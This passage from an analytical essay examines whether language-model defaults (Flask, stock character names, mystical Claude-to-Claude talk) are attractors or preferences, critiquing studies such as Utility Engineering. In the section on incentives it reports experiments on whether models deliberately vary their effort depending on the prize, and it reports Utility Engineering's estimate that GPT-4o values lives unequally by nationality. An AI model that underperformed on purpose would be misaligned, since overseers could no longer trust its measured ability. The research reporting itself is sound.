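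The paper argues that training objectives matter more than scale. Across the 13 models, size had no clear relation to the average ratio (a correlation of 0.21, well within chance). Mahapatra also trained four small models of the same size from scratch, three of them with an added reward for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out. The average ratio was 0.63 without the reward, and 0.96, 2.16 and 0.78 as the reward got stronger. Changing the objective alone changed the ratios, but in no consistent direction. The strongest reward also made the model far worse at predicting text. An average near 1 can also hide large errors, since a feature at 1.9 and another at 0.1 average to 1.

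Mahapatra also compared four base models with their post-trained versions and found no statistically significant difference. He concludes that post-training doesn't make the distortion worse, but his results don't justify that conclusion. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, from 8 to 105 for OLMo-1B. Headers alone account for most of that increase, and a test on 24 numbers this uneven can easily miss a real change. The model with the highest ratio for "delve into", about 178, was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that some of the familiar style comes from before post-training. However, its training data are newer than the Pile and may already include text by other assistants.

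### Which options a reward can promote

Post-training can reverse which of two options is more likely, but it mostly works with options the model already produces. Song points out that training only acts on the answers it samples. Suppose a model uses Python for half of its trading platforms and Rust for one in 100,000. According to the formula, a reward advantage of about 10.8β would make Rust as likely as Python. But if training samples 1,000 answers to such requests, there is a 99% chance that none of them uses Rust, in which case Rust's higher reward has no effect. Developers can avoid this by adding answers from people or stronger models, which could also introduce a default that has no basis in the original corpus.

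When two options start out almost equally likely, a small change can switch which one is the default. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, yet Parikh found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Some of those differences are probably noise, because v3.2's answers varied a lot and each model had only eight runs per prompt. Claude Code's switch from Prisma to Drizzle, between models with the same reported training data cutoff, could have happened the same way.

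Corpus counts can therefore predict, at best, which options an assistant has available and which was most likely in the base model. Later training may make that option even more likely, as it apparently did for most of the Census categories in OLMo, or make another option the most likely. To explain why an assistant chooses Flask, one would also need to see its fine-tuning examples and rewards, and few developers publish either.

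## When a default returns after it has been pushed away

Researchers sometimes call a model's most common outputs attractors. The word implies that a model would drift back to Flask, for example, after something pushed it towards FastAPI. This is a stronger claim than saying that Flask is its default, and separate runs of the same prompt cannot establish it.

### What counts as an attractor

The term comes from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies processes that apply the same rule to their own result over and over. If x(t) is the state after t steps and f is the rule, then

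$$x(t+1)=f(x(t))$$

A set of states A is an attractor if the process never leaves A once it is inside and moves ever closer to A from every starting point near A. The basin of attraction of A is the set of all starting points from which the process approaches A. Mathematicians use several versions of the definition of an attractor.

The condition about nearby starting points covers disturbances, because a small push gives the process a new starting point. For example, the rule "square the number" leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged. Repeated squaring takes 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and on towards 0, so 0 is an attractor, and its basin contains every number between −1 and 1. But 1 is not an attractor, because a process that starts at 0.99 also approaches 0, and one that starts at 1.01 grows without limit. An attractor can also be a cycle, such as two states that alternate.

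Language models usually sample their output, so f gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single result. In practice, one has to check whether the process reaches A from many starting points, stays there for a long time, and returns after being pushed away.

We can't answer any of these questions from a high modal share. Twist and colleagues sent every request in their web-server experiment to a fresh session, so there was no continuing process to disturb. Each answer was independent of the one before, so for any one model, Flask was as likely after a FastAPI answer as after another Flask answer.

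A researcher could test whether a default returns by asking a model for repeated revisions. Suppose two models both use Flask in 88% of their first answers. The researcher rewrites some of these Flask programs in FastAPI, then asks each model to improve them ten times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. One model switches a FastAPI program back to Flask in 20% of rounds, and the other does so in 0.1%. If programs that return to Flask stay there, 89% of the first model's programs will be in Flask after ten rounds, but only 1% of the second model's. Two models with the same default could therefore differ in whether Flask is an attractor, meaning a default they return to after being pushed away from it. Real models seem far more likely to behave like the second, because code that starts in FastAPI nearly always continues in FastAPI.

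### Processes that feed on their own output

Repeated paraphrasing is the clearest example of such a process. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models reword 1,000 English sentences written by people, then reword each result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two versions of a sentence. For example, when rewording a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and a "protection" in round 8, and several other words alternated too.

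To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated how much each text differed from the one two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. In another test, which used paragraphs, they demanded more varied grammar in the prompt. Texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

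Some kind of cycle was to be expected. In each round the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which makes the process nearly deterministic. A deterministic process with a finite number of possible texts must eventually return to one it has already produced, and from then on it repeats itself. It is surprising, though, that this took so few rounds and that the cycle had only two steps.

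Wang and colleagues attribute the two-step cycle to the requirement that a paraphrase differ from its source. The model can't keep repeating one text, but the version before the source is always an acceptable answer. When they also gave the model that earlier version and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

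The researchers then disturbed the process by editing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The edits themselves may account for part of the drop, since two texts with separate 5% edits would differ by up to about 0.1 even if the model's wording were otherwise identical. The cycle also persisted when they switched between four prompts or four models.

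This process comes closer to meeting the definition than any other iterated process researchers have reported. The main gap is that each sentence had only one starting version, so we don't know whether a different human wording of the same sentence would have led to the same pair of texts.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested many more starting points in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. One model drew a picture from a text, and another described the picture, which gave the first model its next text. The researchers ran 100 very different opening texts at each of seven temperatures, for 100 rounds each. One loop began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

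The 700 final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palace interiors. The count is approximate, because the clustering method always produces groups, and it produced more of them (mostly 15 to 20) when Hintze and colleagues analysed each temperature separately. The loops also kept changing instead of settling on single pictures. After about 20 rounds, the average change from one description to the next stopped shrinking, at a cosine distance (0 means no difference) of about 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

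Hintze and colleagues let some loops run for 1,000 rounds but didn't analyse those runs systematically. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. A single motif doesn't strictly meet the definition, because a loop can leave it without an outside push. The whole collection of motifs might meet it, if the loops only move from one motif to another. To test this, someone would have to push a settled loop out of the collection and see whether it came back.

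*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which successive pictures mostly had a similarity above 0.75 from the second round onward. This is weaker evidence for an attractor, because the pictures can change less from round to round even if different starting points lead to different results.

Hintze told Scimex that the motifs largely reflect what people take pictures of, which is a version of the frequency account. The study didn't count lighthouses in the training data, but the idea is plausible and doesn't require any special pull towards those motifs. Suppose the subject of a picture has a 70% chance of surviving each round, and otherwise the describing model replaces it with a draw from its prior. After ten rounds, only about 3% of loops (0.7 to the power of 10) would still have their original subject.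 If lighthouses made up 40% of the prior, they would make up roughly 40% of the final pictures, and any particular lighthouse would eventually give way to something else. Hintze and colleagues cite theoretical work in which information passed along a chain of people similarly drifts towards what they already expected.

When two copies of Claude talk to each other for enough turns, they converge on language that resembles Buddhism or Eastern mysticism, according to the interview with Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on this "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the card on the models' "consistent gravitation" towards such themes. Luisa Rodriguez, who also interviewed Fish, mentions Sanskrit terms and pages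 with almost nothing on them but full stops.

Rodriguez adds that this happened in several experiments, with different instances of the model, and even when a conversation began with hostility. That suggests that conversations can reach the same state from many starting points. However, a hostile opening only changes where a conversation starts, so it doesn't show whether a settled conversation would return to that state after an interruption. A researcher could test this by interrupting a settled conversation with a request for a web server and seeing whether the mystical talk resumed. The result would probably depend on how much of the earlier transcript the two copies could still read.

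Text like this is surely rare in any training corpus, and Claude doesn't write it by default when asked an ordinary question. So even if the state is an attractor, it is not the most likely form for a single answer.

Writing one answer is also a repeated process, because the model adds a token and then starts again from the longer text. Some outputs that Kwon and Zou collected from near-empty prompts repeated the same phrase over and over. They looked for phrases of at least ten characters that occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. Such phrases appeared in 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek's models and 10.3% of outputs from Qwen's. In more than 96% of these cases, the repetition continued until the output reached the 4,096-token limit.

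Text clearly stays in one of these loops once it enters, though most outputs never enter one. Kwon and Zou didn't test what happens when a loop is disturbed. If someone inserted a new sentence into the loop and the model soon went back to repeating the same phrase, that would be good evidence of an attractor with a small basin.

### What takes over when a default is ruled out

Users can also push a model off its default by forbidding it. The default then can't return, but another option may become almost as dominant. If nothing else about the distribution changes, removing an option with probability p₁ divides all the other probabilities by 1 − p₁, so the runner-up's probability becomes

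$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_1}$$

With Flask at 88% and FastAPI at 9%, a ban on Flask would raise FastAPI to 75%.

Parikh found a similar pattern across models. When models were asked for a condiment in the One-Word Census, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. But these figures pool the answers of 105 models, none of which was told to avoid the most common answer. They show that models which don't give the most common answer mostly agree on the next one, but not what a model that normally says "ketchup" would say if it couldn't.

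Models also differ in how far they depart from the shared answers. Of the different answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave outside the most common ones, 82% ranked second or third overall in their category. For Phi-4, the figure was 18%.

Parikh did push the models directly away from a default in one case, using an earlier version of the Census with 44 models. When asked for a fruit, the models gave four different answers. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The models didn't return to the old default, because the new request had a strong default too.

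Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured the effect of a ban in more detail in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages under various instructions. Without special instructions, a few names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. They measured the probability that two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories shared a name. They then split this probability into matches on familiar names, which made up at least 2% of a model's characters before any intervention, and matches on all other names.

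| Method | Match on a familiar name | Match on another name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Second model that checks names against earlier stories | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Several suggested sets of names, with a strict limit on reuse | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

(These are averages over 19 of the models, because Llama 3.3 70B rarely names its characters.)

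Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the result in the second row a balloon effect, in which suppressing one part of the distribution makes another part grow. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock after the ban. On average, matches on familiar names fell by nearly seven percentage points, while matches on other names rose by about one, so the ban removed most of the repetition and displaced some of it. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones.

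Rescaling could explain much of the increase. If the banned names had made up half of all characters, rescaling would double every other name's share. The chance of a match among those names would then quadruple, from about 0.3% to 1.2%, which is close to the observed 1.4%.

The ban also had other effects, because the list was part of the prompt. In the English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%, as the models invented more names. Llama 3.3 70B named far more of its characters when given the list, including 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine, and its match rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect on the average match rate, although the rate rose in 13 of the 20 models.

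Mozo Quesada and colleagues call names like Elara "attractors". However, most of their methods produced each story separately, so these names are common choices across independent stories. The ban made a different name the most common, but the researchers did not test whether the original would return.

### When a default gives way

A model's default often matters little once its context contains an alternative. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) writes that he has found coding agents work well in projects whose libraries are too new or too private to have been in the training data, though he had expected agents to push programmers towards the best-known tools. The agents read enough of the existing code to pick up its patterns, then test their own output and fix what fails. When he wants an agent to use one of his own new tools, he starts by telling it to read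 the tool's help text.

This is one programmer's experience, and Willison gives no counts. He treats which tools agents recommend as a separate question. But his account fits the argument from conditional frequency, because a library that appears throughout a project is very likely to appear in the next file. In the study of deprecated functions, models likewise tended to write whichever call, old or new, had originally followed the same code.

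The change lasts only as long as the context does. If the same user opens an empty project the next day, the model's original default will be back. This return doesn't make the default an attractor, because the weights never changed and the new session starts without the code that had shifted the probabilities.

Users can also ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such method, verbalized sampling, as a remedy for typicality bias. The model lists several answers with a probability for each, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even if the list always includes the most likely answer, the user no longer gets it every time.

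Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of this for names. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggested five sets of names with probabilities. Even without a penalty for reuse, this cut the match rate from 7.3% to 0.8%. The placeholders alone probably didn't cause the drop, because when the models used them but assigned the names directly, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models. The share of English names that appear in US records fell only to 43%, compared with 20% under the ban. The method used about 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

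Even with verbalized sampling, Elara remained the most common name throughout one Qwen model's run of 209 stories, given to 9% to 12% of characters. To displace it, the researchers had to count names across stories and penalise those that recurred.

For code, varying the choice of framework isn't always an improvement, since a programmer usually wants a suitable one, not a random one. Asking for several options may still help by showing the user the alternatives.

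Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect carries over to new sessions. Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. A ratio of 1 would match the spread of the human answers. With enough training examples, all four models came close to 1 on all three surveys. On the programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and also moved closer to 1.

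Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's collision probability C(q) can be from that of the data, C(p):

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof treats a collision as the event that two independent draws match. An event's probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence for a pair of independent draws is twice that for a single draw, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-draw KL divergence.

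Fine-tuning on examples reduces the KL divergence, so enough fine-tuning must bring the model's spread close to that of the examples. But even with a divergence of 0.01, a model trained on data with a collision probability of 0.38 could still have one anywhere from 0.28 to 0.48. The examples also need to be varied.

Training against particular phrases may not carry over to other languages. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused expressions. The share of its English stories that began with the most common opening was half what it had been before, but the most common Spanish opening was unchanged.

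All of these methods work more easily if the model already produces the alternatives at least sometimes. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for such alternatives in 1.1 million poems by 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. The poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Counting each word once per poem, the most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a collection of 1,442 human poems.

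That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. Matthews and Hamilton also point out that the human poems are published work and don't have the same mix of forms and topics.

Even so, each model also made many less common choices. Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, each used between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words. Some of this variety must come from the prompts, since a poem about prison needs different words from one about the sea. But the models can produce many rhymes they rarely use, and a more specific prompt or further training could bring these out.

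## The difference between a peak and a preference

People often describe a model that nearly always writes Flask as preferring Flask. Twist and colleagues use the word "preferences" in their title, while the title of the Microsoft paper on context denies that models have any. The difference has practical consequences. If Flask is only the most likely continuation of a short request, a user who wants FastAPI just has to name it. A model that preferred Flask might also recommend Flask in code reviews or convert a working FastAPI project to it.

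### Comparison and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. The evaluation concerns value, usually as it bears on what the agent should do. It is subjective because it belongs to the agent, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. Because it is comparative, it always involves at least two things, whereas someone can call a single thing good.

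A probability distribution can have a peak without any evaluation of the outcomes. A die weighted towards six lands on six most often, but it doesn't rank six above five. Unlike a die, a language model computes a probability for each option, such as "flask" and "fastapi", but a higher probability only means that a word is more likely to come next. In a news report about a flood, for example, a model may give "destroyed" a higher probability than "spared" without preferring that the houses be destroyed.

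People can also have a peak without a preference. Suppose someone says "seven" whenever a magician asks for a number from 0 to 10. If offered raffle tickets numbered 4 and 7, the same person takes whichever is nearer and wouldn't pay extra for the 7. Another person, who considers 7 lucky, says "seven" just as often but would pay extra for that ticket. Their answers to the magician are identical, so we can tell which of them has a preference only from how they choose raffle tickets.

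In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but many still infer preferences from choices, an approach called "revealed preference". The basic consistency rule for such inferences, the weak axiom, is that someone who picks X when Y is available shouldn't pick Y on another occasion when X is available.

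Suppose a model writes Flask when the request leaves the framework open, but picks FastAPI when the user names both. If FastAPI counts as available in the open request, the model has violated the weak axiom, and its choices reveal no consistent preference. If FastAPI doesn't count as available there, the model didn't choose between the two, so its use of Flask isn't evidence of how it ranks them. Either way, the open request doesn't show that the model prefers Flask.

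The two requests may differ in more than the options they offer. A user who mentions FastAPI may seem to want it, and picking it would then be a reasonable guess about what the user wants. A single comparison can't rule this out.

### Five tests for the web server

The simplest test is to name the alternatives in the prompt, for example by asking for a server "in Flask or FastAPI, whichever you choose", so the model no longer has to come up with FastAPI by itself.

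The choice should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded or the options are reordered. A model that always takes the first option will pick Flask in every run that lists Flask first, which is easy to mistake for a strong preference.

Transitivity means that choices between pairs fit into one order. If a model picks Flask over FastAPI and FastAPI over Django, it should pick Flask over Django. The probabilities from an open request are automatically transitive because numbers have an order. Testing for transitivity therefore requires a separate prompt for each pair. Philosophers illustrate the problem with circular preferences with a stamp collector who pays ten cents for every exchange and ends up with the stamp she started with. A coding agent with circular choices could convert a server from Django to FastAPI, then to Flask, then back to Django, using up computing time at every step.

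Failing this test doesn't prove that there are no preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form a circle because each comparison depends on a different ball. A programmer could likewise favour Flask over FastAPI for simplicity, FastAPI over Django for speed, and Django over Flask for its built-in features.

A preference should also hold when the preferred option is worse in some other way, at least up to a point. It isn't obvious what counts as worse for a language model, so a researcher would do best to start with something that already affects its choices. Suppose the model reliably picks whichever of two Flask programs passes more tests. The researcher can then offer it a choice between a Flask program that fails one test in ten and a FastAPI program that passes them all, and widen the gap until the model switches.

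Finally, the choice should depend on relevant facts, not on irrelevant ones such as the colour of the user's office. If the server has to hold thousands of slow connections open at once, that is a reason to use FastAPI, which its developers built for this kind of work.

The table gives invented results for four models with the same default. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model picks Flask, and the last three rows average over both orders of the options.

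| Situation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Both named, Flask first | 91% | 93% | 14% | 97% |
| Both named, FastAPI first | 87% | 9% | 10% | 96% |
| Separate pairs, including Django | One order, Flask on top | First-named option wins | One order, FastAPI on top | One order, Flask on top |
| Flask version fails 1 test in 10 | 70% | 51% | 3% | 96% |
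| Flask version fails 5 tests in 10 | 4% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| Thousands of open connections | 18% | 52% | 2% | 96% |

Model A prefers Flask by every test. It still chooses Flask when Flask has a small disadvantage, but not when the disadvantage is large or there is a good reason to choose something else. Model B takes whichever framework comes first, so its 88% is only a peak. Model C prefers FastAPI, so inferring its preference from its default would give the opposite answer.

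Model D is a less clear case. It picks Flask whichever program comes first, and still picks it when half the tests fail. That is an extremely strong preference if consistency is the only criterion, but if a preference requires evaluating the options, it looks more like a habit, because nothing about the two programs seems to affect the choice.

Real results would probably be less tidy. A model might pick Flask over every rival but choose among the others in a cycle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. That would still be compatible with a preference for Flask, since an agent can have a favourite without ranking the rest.

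### Recommendations that don't match the code

For code, the closest equivalent to these tests is a third experiment by Twist and colleagues, who asked the same eight models three times per project to "list, in order" the best libraries or languages. They averaged the ranks and compared them with what the models had used in 100 programs each. For the five projects that left the language open, the top recommendation was also the most-used language in only 7 of 40 cases. On the low-latency trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and Llama 3.2 ranked Rust first, but none of the eight used its top choice most often.

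The figure is low partly because Twist and colleagues chose projects for which Python was a poor choice. On the web-server request, seven of the eight models most often used the framework they ranked first. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ranked FastAPI first but used Flask in 69% of its programs. This resembles the model that writes Flask by default but picks FastAPI when shown both, although Haiku was listing the best frameworks rather than choosing one to use.

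Twist and colleagues also compared whole rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and found no statistically significant correlation for any language project. But a model often used only one or two languages for a project, and all the languages it never used tied for last place, which left little order to compare. The web-server results weren't significant for any model either, even though most of the first choices matched.

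A model that recommends one programming language and uses another isn't necessarily inconsistent. Asking which language is best is different from asking which one the model favours. A programmer can sincerely recommend Rust for a trading platform and still write the first version in Python because it takes an afternoon.

The mismatch has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no single ranking of languages, only separate answers to separate questions. Twist and colleagues lean toward this explanation, though they don't claim to know what happens inside the models. Or the model may have a ranking that doesn't affect the code it writes. Or the mismatch may only reflect two prompts with different peaks. Presumably, articles about the best languages for fast trading tend to start with C++, while short requests for code tend to be followed by Python. The frequency account would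 predict this difference.

In a follow-up experiment, Twist and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes models more likely to use the languages they recommend. They repeated the five language projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, adding one of three instructions: to think step by step about the language, to double-check the choice, or to list the best languages first and use the list. The most-used language matched the top recommendation in 3 of 10 cases without these instructions and in 23 of 30 with them. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini wrote every program in Python without the instructions, but wrote 88% in C++ when told to think step by step.

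This is consistent with the models having a ranking that reasoning carries over into the code, but also with two separate peaks. Once the reasoning has named C++, the code that follows is very likely to be in C++, just as code after "from fastapi import" is very likely to use FastAPI. Telling the models to use the list is also close to telling them to make the code agree with it.

One result supports the view that there is no single ranking. For a library that runs tasks in parallel, GPT-4o-mini had recommended C++ first, but with all three additions it used Rust most often. A better test would put a ranking from another source into the context, with an unsuitable language at the top. If the model followed that ranking as closely as its own, its own recommendations would have no special influence on its code.

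### Consistent rankings of outcomes

Outside code, researchers have run some of these tests on a large scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcome descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually sampled each prompt ten times and showed every pair in both orders.

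They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much a model values each outcome, that would explain the choices. In their version, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². To compare x with y, they divide the gap between the two averages by the square root of the summed variances:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts d into the probability that the model picks x. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, d is 1 and the model should pick x 84% of the time. A model with no consistent ranking would fit this formula badly.

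More capable models ranked outcomes more consistently. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce a circle 25% of the time. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's rankings hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues added typing errors, reworded the question, renamed the options or put long software-engineering logs at the start of the prompt.

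They also asked questions without listing any options, for example which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, based on their choices in comparisons, more than 60% of the time. A peak can therefore be a fair guide to a ranking, though it was wrong in a large minority of cases.

Position affected some answers even in the best models. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was option A. It always picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, because the utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders.

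That evidence is weaker than it looks, because averaging would also improve the fit if "A" had a built-in advantage that decided close cases, whether or not that advantage expressed anything. The example also doesn't show that GPT-4o values the two options equally, because the model may have no ranking of them at all. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car. The published example goes from $3,000 to $10,000, so it can't distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

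### What changes when the question changes

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* is an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this from the model's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this hierarchy appeared because there was no neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two scales. It ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side. When a five-point scale added "No preference", GPT-4o chose that answer in every comparison.

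So the ranking may only break ties when the model has to answer, like a person taking the nearer raffle ticket. But Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't show what would happen to the ten-to-one figure. The neutral answer could also come from post-training, which probably teaches models to say that all lives matter equally. In that case, "No preference" would just be the peak for a different prompt, and no better evidence of the model's real view than the ranking.

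Khan and colleagues found other effects of format. They gave five models opinion survey questions and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the text of an answer. These changes often moved the responses by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. In another experiment, the models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express different cultural values. The models' ratings for several of these values changed when they had to write an explanation first.

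The stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues report don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies asked about different things. A model's choice between saving a child and preserving some software should stay the same under almost any rewording. But a model is nearly indifferent between two versions of a letter with the same content, so a small change in the prompt can easily reverse its choice.

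*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a similar division. The setting in which a model works changed its choices far more than paraphrasing, option order or temperature did. Rankings across all 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but rankings within more subjective categories shifted, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by large factors. The neutral setting produced its own set of choices, not an average of the others. The choice between Flask and FastAPI is probably closer to the subjective cases, since both are reasonable for most small servers.

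Stable answers aren't always about the model's own preferences. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable outcomes were stable under rewording and reordering but differed between models. The purpose was to see whether models can stand in for people in surveys, so a model could give a stable answer about what customers like without liking anything itself.

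Numerical judgments seem to be less consistent than rankings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied six models' answers to questions such as how much a person would pay for an item. The answers were far from consistent with any single set of utilities. Although these, too, were judgments about someone else's preferences, they show that a model can predict roughly which flight a traveller would choose without giving consistent estimates of how much more that flight is worth.

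### Whether models give anything up

A model's preference ranking could be consistent yet affect only its answers to questions about rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this possibility with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

They first repeated the forced choices for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models.

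Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prize was a sponsor's funding for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the texts in pairs without seeing the prize. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time when the judges didn't call a tie (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

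The models could have written better texts. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to make an effort, the new text won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The judges could therefore see a difference when there was one, so their judgment doesn't explain why the prizes failed.

However, in three of the four categories, the two prizes differed only in whose lives they saved. If the models' rankings of countries are merely tie-breaks, as the results with a neutral option suggest, we would expect little difference in how well they performed for either prize. But texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no prize. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this may be a trained reaction to harmful requests. Still, it shows that the consequences described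 in a prompt can change how well a model performs.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested more directly whether models would give something up for a topic they favour. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings. The most frequent topics, which the researchers call "conversational attractors", are peaks in the sense used here. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer. One room had letters about that model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

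In some sessions, once the model had read four letters, the favourite room began to cost 20 coins and the criticism room 2, out of a budget of 200. In other sessions, the rooms paid coins instead, 2 in the favourite room and 20 in the criticism room. The table shows the average number of letters each model read per session in the favourite room, then in the criticism room.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs more | Criticism pays more |
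|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

(The 2.6 follows from the 26% share that Tagliabue and Dung give for that room.)

The first column shows why a peak is an unreliable guide. To one of the wordings, Sonnet 4's answers mentioned consciousness 80 times, and Sonnet 3.7's mentioned AI 78 times. These are almost equally strong peaks. Yet Sonnet 4 read more than half of its letters in the favourite room, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly over all four. (Sonnet 3.7's topics were less concentrated under another wording, which could explain some of the difference.)

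Opus 4 comes closest to having a preference that survives a cost, since its favourite room stayed ahead in all three conditions. But there were only ten sessions per condition, and the lead in the last column is small. It is also doubtful that the coins were a real cost. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, and one payment let a model read every letter in a room. In the paying condition, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, even though they bought nothing. Mentioning a reward may simply make collecting it the most likely thing for a model to write next.

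Tagliabue and Dung count a significant correlation between a model's statements and its behaviour as a stable preference, but acknowledge that this wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks preferences require consciousness or a particular internal structure. They also gave models a questionnaire about well-being, and the answers generally changed when they added something that should have made no difference, such as a request for a flower emoji after every word.

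### Whether the distinction holds up

Someone could argue that the distinction makes no sense for a language model, which only produces tokens according to their probabilities. When it answers "A" in a forced choice, it samples from a distribution with a peak at "A", just as it samples from one with a peak at "flask" when it writes a program. So if the forced choice shows a preference, the program does too. On this view, a preference in a language model can only be a stable disposition to produce something, and 88 Flask programs out of 100 are good evidence of one.

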